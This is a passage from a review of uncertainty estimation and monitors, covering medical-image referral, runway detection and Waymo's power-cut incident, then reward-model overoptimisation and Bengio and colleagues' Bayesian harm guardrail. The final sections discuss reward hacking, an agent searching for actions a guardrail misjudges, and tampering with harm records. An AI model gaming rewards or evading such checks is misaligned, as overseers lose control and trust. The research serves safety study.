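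Dropout, the approximate Bayesian method in the comparison, gave inconsistent results. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it improved the AURC of a convolutional network from 0.093 to 0.081 but worsened the transformer's from 0.010 to 0.018. In the sleep study, the version of CNN-GRU that best detected shifted recordings was no better than a single network at choosing which windows to refer.

The two tests disagree most sharply on medical images. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In one task, they trained the networks on scans showing moderate disease at most and tested them on scans showing severe disease. The table gives the AUROC for recognising the severe scans as unusual, and the accuracy on those scans before and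 after referring the most uncertain half to an expert. Each ensemble has three members.

| Method | Detection AUROC | Accuracy | Accuracy after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radial variational ensemble | 0.797 | 54.4% | 58.0% |
| Mean-field variational ensemble | 0.604 | 73.5% | 87.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.568 | 74.5% | 89.8% |
| MAP | 0.440 | 74.4% | 93.2% |
| Dropout | 0.349 | 86.4% | 99.5% |

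These methods rank in exactly the opposite order on detection as they do on performance after referral. Across all twelve methods that Band and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between the two is about −0.86, although several of the methods are closely related.

Severe disease has mostly the same signs as moderate disease, but stronger, so a good network should diagnose it correctly and may do so with confidence. Dropout diagnosed severe scans correctly and confidently, which made them hard to distinguish from familiar ones. The radial ensemble, a variant of variational inference, had the best detection score because it was unsure about severe scans, but it was also the worst at diagnosing them and got almost half wrong.

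### Setting a threshold for an unknown threat

Scores such as the AUROC and AURC summarize performance across all thresholds, but a monitor in use needs a single threshold. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested ways to choose that threshold without knowing what kind of unusual input will arrive. They used the same three familiar datasets and nine threats as Guérin and colleagues, with two networks and four monitors, for 216 combinations in total.

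The threshold for each combination was chosen on four tuning sets. The first contained only familiar images. The second added examples of the threat the monitor would face, the third added the eight other threats instead, and the fourth added all nine.

They first chose thresholds by the F1 score, counting each rejected error as a correct detection. In 116 of 864 cases, the resulting monitor rejected everything. If 90% of the predictions in a tuning set are wrong, a monitor that rejects them all has an F1 score of 0.95. They therefore balanced the tuning sets before using F1, and also tried

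$$\text{g-mean}=\sqrt{\text{recall}\times\text{specificity}}$$

where recall is the share of wrong predictions rejected and specificity is the share of correct ones accepted. A monitor that rejects everything has a specificity of zero, so its g-mean is also zero.

Thresholds worked best when the tuning set included the actual threat. Without such examples, adding other threats didn't help, and tuning on familiar images alone with the g-mean worked best. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the spread of scores in a mixed set. The monitor scores some altered images as unusual although the network labels them correctly, and some adversarial images as normal although the network mislabels them, so no single threshold works for both.

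Setting the threshold by balanced F1 caught more errors, while setting it by the g-mean rejected fewer correct predictions, so the choice also depends on whether missing an error or rejecting a correct prediction is worse. The common practice of setting the threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions did worse than the g-mean on both combined scores.

A threshold also can't separate predictions that have the same score. Jaeger and colleagues found that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounded about 82% of a transformer's confidences on CIFAR-10 to exactly 1. As a result, the AUROC for separating right and wrong answers fell from 0.949 to 0.859. Using 64-bit numbers mostly fixed the problem.

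### Retina scans from another country

Band and colleagues also trained networks on 35,126 scans from the United States and tested them on 2,929 from India, where the patients and cameras were different. The table shows accuracy before and after referring the most uncertain half of each country's scans.

| Method | US | US after referral | India | India after referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 88.6% | 95.9% | 86.2% | 87.6% |
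| Dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 92.4% |
| Mean-field variational | 85.7% | 94.5% | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| Mean-field variational ensemble | 87.8% | 95.4% | 87.0% | 93.7% |

The MAP network's accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, but referral almost stopped working. If half of 1,000 scans were referred, about 20 errors would be missed in the US and 62 in India, where referring scans at random would miss 69. The usual measure for such diagnoses, the AUROC for telling diseased eyes from healthy ones, was higher in India (0.922) than in the US (0.874), so a hospital that checked only that number would have overlooked the problem.

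Before referral, the mean-field variational network was two percentage points less accurate than the MAP network on Indian scans, but its uncertainty was more useful for deciding which scans to refer. After referral, only about 40 errors per 1,000 scans would go uncaught.

These figures assume that the hospital refers half of the Indian scans. With a threshold fixed on US scans, it would probably refer fewer. The MAP network was usually more certain about an Indian scan than about an American one (its uncertainty detected Indian scans with an AUROC of 0.376). Using some labelled Indian scans to choose the networks' settings, but not for training, improved both accuracy and referral. This fits Dang and colleagues' finding that examples of the expected threat help.

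Screening programmes use random audits as a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes an evaluation of 20,258 English screening episodes in which software replaced the first human grader. People reviewed every scan the software marked as diseased and a random 10% of those it marked as healthy. A random audit can find errors the model makes with full confidence, and reviewers can use it to estimate how many errors are missed.

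Such an audit needs many cases. In the invented stream, checking 10% of the 830 accepted predictions would find about five errors, too few to tell the two models apart. With 100,000 inputs, the same 10% audit would give estimates of about 5,170 escaped errors for the worse model and 4,670 for the better one, with a standard error of about 220 on the worse model's estimate.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

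*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* shows both the benefits and drawbacks of flagging unusual inputs. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a network to locate the runway in images taken during landing, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

They combined three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the system was designed for. The second rejects images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges was rare in training. The third looks for abnormal signals inside the network. They report the safety gain (errors caught), the residual hazard (errors missed) and the availability cost (correct predictions rejected), all as shares of the images. The last column is calculated from their figures.

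| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Unusual images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal signals | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Rejecting images at random would give 20% in the last column, so the first two monitors hardly beat chance on these images. All three together caught about half of the errors but also needlessly rejected 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

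The results changed on corrupted images. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The unusual-image monitor rejected all of them, while the internal monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of images. Only 36% of the images it rejected were errors, much worse than the roughly 82% expected from random rejection.

One likely reason is that the internal monitor examines the signals behind each runway the network detects, so it has nothing to examine when the network misses the runway entirely. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses this type of failure in systems that detect people by training a monitor directly on examples of missed people. The monitor also uses information from a separate, general-purpose vision model, because the detector's own signals can look normal when it fails.

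Guérin and colleagues are right that monitors should be judged by how well they detect the model's errors, but a monitor that doesn't use the model can still be the best way to catch them, because it keeps working when a corruption disrupts the model. However, it also rejects inputs the model can handle. Under the lightest Gaussian noise, the unusual-image monitor rejected nearly every image, although the model was right on 68% of them.

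### When every input has shifted

A referral system works only if reviewers have time for the inputs it flags. Suppose that a new camera shifts all 1,000 inputs in the invented stream. The monitor flags 800, but the reviewers have time for only the usual 170. If the operator releases the other 630 predictions, 830 go out unreviewed, including the 200 that the monitor didn't flag. The model with 44% accuracy makes about 465 errors on these, and the model with 69% accuracy makes about 257. The gap between the models grows from five errors to more than 200. If the operator instead holds the 630 predictions back, those inputs have no answer until someone reviews them.

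Ophthalmologists can have little spare capacity for referrals. Thailand, for example, has 1,500 ophthalmologists for about 4.5 million patients with diabetes, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. If every patient had one scan a year, referring 17% of them would give each ophthalmologist 510 extra cases a year, and referring 80% would give each one 2,400.

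In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, exposing a whole fleet of Waymo's driverless cars to the same distribution shift at once. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests for confirmation spiked, and the backlog delayed responses and added to congestion. Waymo paused the service.

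Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some stopped cars were also blocking others, which is hard to solve if remote assistance treats each car as independent. Waymo responded in part by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively. This change lowers $f_1$ in the formula, and is safe only if $e_1$ is already low.

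A model can also stay formally reliable under a complete shift while becoming useless. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) tests systems that list every diagnosis they can't rule out, with the aim of including the right one at a chosen rate. When the skin images changed from magnified close-ups to ordinary clinical photographs, the lists usually contained the right diagnosis, but they grew to include nearly all five possible diagnoses and so told a doctor almost nothing.

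*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) finds that as shifts grow stronger, a classifier's confidence becomes a worse guide to which inputs it will classify correctly, and recommends adding a separate check for shift. *Suitability Filter* (2025) evaluates a classifier on a whole set of deployment data instead of accepting or rejecting single inputs. An operator could use this evaluation to decide to stop using a model before referrals accumulate.

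### When a fragile but cautious model is acceptable

Lower accuracy on shifted inputs can be a reasonable price for more caution. In the invented stream, the model with 44% accuracy would let through no more errors than the other if its monitor flagged at least

$$1-(1-0.8)\times\frac{0.31}{0.56}\approx 89\%$$

of the shifted inputs, instead of 80%.

Better accuracy on ordinary inputs can also offset a model's fragility. Because 810 ordinary predictions pass the monitor, cutting their error rate by 0.6 points makes up for the five extra errors on shifted inputs. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) beat a single network by about six points on clean CIFAR-10 images. With an advantage of only two points, the fragile model would still produce fewer errors that pass the monitor if less than about 26% of inputs had shifted. Without a monitor, that limit would be about 7%. A fragile model therefore depends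 much more on the monitor and on the people who handle the inputs it flags.

It also depends on what happens after a referral. A clinic can often retake a blurred photograph while the patient is still there, but an aircraft about to land immediately needs another way to find the runway. In Thailand, half of the ophthalmologists work in Bangkok, and most patients with diabetes live at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise, so a needless referral can send a patient on a long journey.

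Even where referral is easy, a monitor can catch wrong predictions only if the model is uncertain about them. This is doubtful for the corruption behind the example's 44%. Under heavy pixelation, the small convolutional Bayesian neural network (BNN) that Izmailov and colleagues tested was worse calibrated than the MAP solution. A monitor could therefore catch far fewer than 80% of the errors. Researchers could measure this share directly for the larger network, since later studies have reused its HMC samples on corrupted images.

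## Reward models and Bayesian guardrails for AI systems

In the cases so far, the shift came from outside the model, from fog, a new camera or a power cut. But a language model trained to earn high scores from another network causes the shift itself, because its answers move towards whatever that network scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake.

### How optimisation finds the errors in a score

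A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, ask which is better, and fit the score $r$ so that

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

A lead of two points therefore means an 88% chance of being preferred. The developers can then draw $n$ answers and keep the highest-scoring one (best-of-$n$ sampling), or use reinforcement learning to change the language model's weights, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

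Both methods can lead to overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the stage at which a higher learned score means a lower true one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As they optimised answers against a smaller model, the gold score rose and then fell.

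A detector helps less here than on an ordinary stream of inputs. Suppose, for example, that one answer in 1,000 is bad but has some feature that the reward model scores above everything else, and that a detector discards 80% of these answers.

| Answers drawn | Bad answer wins, no detector | Bad answer wins, with detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 18% |
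| 12,500 | over 99.9% | 92% |

The detector prevents about 80% of the failures when there are few draws, as it would in a runtime monitor. With 12,500 draws it prevents hardly any, because the search almost always finds a bad answer that the detector misses.

### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried to limit the problem with five reward models instead of one. The five shared a pretrained model and a training set, and differed only in their random last layer and the order of the data. Besides the mean score $\bar R$, the team tested two cautious rules:

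$$R_{\text{lowest}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{penalised}}=\bar R-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i-\bar R)^2$$

Suppose four models score an answer at 3 and the fifth scores it at −2. The mean is 2, the lowest score is −2, and the penalised score with $\lambda=0.5$ is 0. A second answer that all five models score at 1.5 would rank below the first by the mean, but above it by either the lowest score or the penalised score.

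Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion weights and reversed a quarter of its preferences to imitate disagreement among human raters. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Averaging the ensemble's scores led to overoptimisation, but neither cautious rule did. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score.

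Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained a language model five times from different random seeds and fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On familiar data, the 25 models had similar accuracy. At the largest model size, they picked the preferred summary of a Reddit post 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

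This diversity made ensembles more useful for choosing summaries by best-of-$n$ sampling. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the original language model's 90% of the time when the ensemble's members came from different pretraining runs, 87.3% when they shared one, and 85.3% when a single reward model replaced the ensemble. Using the lowest of the members' scores worked less well than other ways of combining them, and using the mean was usually best or close to it.

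However, all members of an ensemble shared some errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length, but models trained for factual accuracy learned to write short ones that left out numbers. None of the rules for combining scores can correct such errors, because if all five models give a bad answer 3 points, its mean, lowest and penalised scores are all 3.

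Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same way. Similarly, a single training point made wide ReLU networks fairly confident about much larger inputs.

The gold model may explain part of the difference between the two studies. It is also a neural network, so if it overrates the same habits as the reward model, its score won't fall when the language model exploits them. In a related result, Eisenstein and colleagues found that a judge that had never trained on the preference data revealed more overoptimisation than one that had.

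### Reward uncertainty in 2026

Newer methods estimate uncertainty more cheaply. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four designs, including small ensembles, dropout and a Bayesian last layer. In the Bayesian version, a fixed language model turns each answer into features $z$, the score is a weighted sum of them, and the uncertainty is

$$u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{pairs}}(z^+-z^-)(z^+-z^-)^\top$$

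where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the features of the preferred and the rejected answer. If the training pairs never differed along some direction, the weight there keeps its prior variance, $1/\lambda$, but as in other linear models, this only widens the error bar. The design still gives no warning if a bad answer has the same features as good ones, as photographs of dogs did for a network trained on cats.

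The Bayesian layer scored highest in most settings, but not in all. The choice and size of the underlying language model mattered most, and larger models appeared more overconfident. The comparison used fixed sets of answers and deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show which design would best withstand optimisation.

Even a correct posterior isn't automatically cautious. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one standard Bayesian treatment of reinforcement learning rewards uncertainty. With $\beta$ as the weight of the penalty for leaving the original model, the treatment replaces an uncertain score with the first expression below. The second is their cautious alternative, which assumes that an adversary can tilt the distribution of scores at a cost:

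$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{r/\beta}\bigr]\qquad\text{or}\qquad-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr]$$

For the answer with four scores of 3 and one of −2, the two formulas give 2.78 and −0.42 at $\beta=1$, on either side of the mean of 2. The cautious formula approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the lowest score as $\beta$ shrinks. For Gaussian scores, it equals the penalised score with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. Hahami and colleagues stress that the formula depends on a well-calibrated distribution of scores, which an ensemble with shared errors lacks.

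*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that predicts an interval for each score, calibrated on held-out answers so that 90% of the true ratings fall inside. When each method was tested on the half of one test set where it was most certain, this model's mean squared error was 0.387, compared with 0.433 for a deep ensemble. But the 90% guarantee assumes that new answers resemble the held-out ones, and reinforcement learning steadily makes them less similar. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave broader tests during reinforcement learning to future work.

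Keeping a language model close to its starting point isn't a dependable substitute. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on fixed data made reasoning models exploit errors in the reward more (reward hacking) when they later trained on their own answers.

### A cautious choice among plausible hypotheses

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that checks each action before an AI system takes it. The guardrail keeps a posterior over hypotheses about how the world works, each of which gives the action a probability of causing harm. It uses the highest probability among the hypotheses that remain plausible, rather than the average, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

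To decide which hypotheses are plausible, one ranks them by posterior probability and keeps each one that holds at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for itself and everything ranked above it. Suppose there are three:

| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1% |
| B | 0.08 | 50% |
| C | 0.02 | 90% |

The average probability of harm is 6.7%, so a guardrail that uses the average would allow the action at a threshold of 10%. With $\alpha=0.05$, the cautious rule keeps A and B, uses B's 50% probability of harm, and blocks the action. With $\alpha=0.01$, it also keeps C, uses C's 90%, and still blocks the action. With $\alpha=0.1$, it keeps only A and allows the action.

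The guarantee depends on the prior probability of the true hypothesis, $P(i^*)$. The true hypothesis generated the data, so the inverse of its posterior probability doesn't rise on average. A positive quantity with that property has at most a probability $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. With probability at least $1-\delta$, then, the posterior probability of the truth never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$. If $\alpha$ is smaller than this, the truth always stays among the plausible hypotheses $I^\alpha$, and

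$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,i^*)\ \le\ \max_{i\in I^\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid x,i)$$

The bound holds at every time and for every action $x$ at once, even if the data distribution changes. A system therefore can't defeat the guardrail by searching for actions whose harm it underestimates, whereas a similar search does defeat a reward model. But the bound requires that the true hypothesis is on a countable list with a prior probability above zero, and that someone can compute the posterior. The guardrail also needs a definition of harm and data relevant to it.

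Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a game small enough for exact calculation. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions whose rewards depend on a hidden string of ten bits, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward is too high. With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, it blocked little and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that simply averages. There are 1,024 possible strings, so a guarantee with $\delta=0.05$ would need an $\alpha$ below 0.00005, which is in the range where the guardrail blocks almost everything and the agent earns little.

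### Which failures carry over

Weights that the training data leave unconstrained mainly make the guardrail too cautious. If plausible hypotheses respond at random to an unfamiliar action, some will predict harm, and the guardrail will block the action. This caution can be useful. Bengio and colleagues point out that "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well while the recording system works. A guardrail that keeps both hypotheses can block a first attempt to tamper with the records, if the true hypothesis counts tampering as harm.

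The theorem is also consistent with D'Angelo and Henning's finding that uncertainty from exact Bayesian inference can stay low on unfamiliar inputs. The guardrail has to bound harm, which doesn't require recognising unusual actions. If the true hypothesis is among those considered and they all imply that an action is safe, then it is safe. But if the true hypothesis is missing, their agreement doesn't show that the action is safe, just as five reward models all scoring lists highly doesn't show that lists are better answers.

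A more serious problem is that a prior chosen for convenience can make even near-exact Bayesian averages predict poorly on corrupted images. A Gaussian prior over a network's weights also fails the theorem's conditions, because the weights are continuous and each exact setting of them has a prior probability of zero. Rounding the weights would formally fix this, but each setting would then have such a small prior probability that the guardrail would have to consider a vast number of them.

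Approximating the posterior distorts a maximum more than an average. Leaving out a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.0005 changes an average by at most about 0.0005, but it can change the highest predicted harm from 90% to 1%. The 720 HMC samples from the CIFAR-10 study would miss such a hypothesis about 70% of the time even if they were independent. Five independent samples would miss a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 10% about 59% of the time. Mean-field approximations and ensembles can lose less accuracy under shift because they leave out part of the posterior's spread, but the missing part may contain the hypothesis that predicts harm.

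### The authors' answers

In 2024, Bengio and colleagues listed most of these difficulties as open problems. They suggested training a neural network to estimate the posterior, with sampling methods as a complement. They hoped that bounds based on partial explanations would remove the need for one hypothesis that describes the whole world correctly. They also asked how to ensure that the agent proposing actions hasn't learned to exploit errors in the estimated risk.

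*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into a network called the Predictor, which estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. The paper addresses the problem of the prior by allowing any causal model that can be written in language, mathematics or code as a hypothesis, and giving shorter ones higher prior probability. This makes it more plausible that the hypotheses include the true one, although a true hypothesis with a long description would still start with a tiny prior probability.

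The newer guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. For example, an increase in the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.3% raises the log-odds by about 1.1. The rule uses the Predictor's averaged probability instead of the most cautious hypothesis, so any error in the average directly affects the rule.

They reply that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit, and that wide safety margins and refusals to answer should cover the remaining error from intractable posteriors and finite data. They argue separately that training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it doesn't push the Predictor toward the coordinated mistakes that a large harm would need. In their example, a harm requires 10,000 misjudgements, each with a probability of 1%. The combined probability would be $10^{-20000}$ if the mistakes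 were independent, though they say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Mistakes can be correlated even when nobody rewards coordination. In the reward models, a single preference for lists affected answers to many different prompts.

The accuracy argument also assumes that the Predictor approaches the true posterior on all but a shrinking share of the questions it will receive in use. Distribution shift can undermine this assumption, and a rare error matters much more if an agent is looking for it. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover adversarial questions, honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, or the safety of agents built around the Predictor. They suggest testing the safety argument by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar training losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare,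 but finding none wouldn't prove it.
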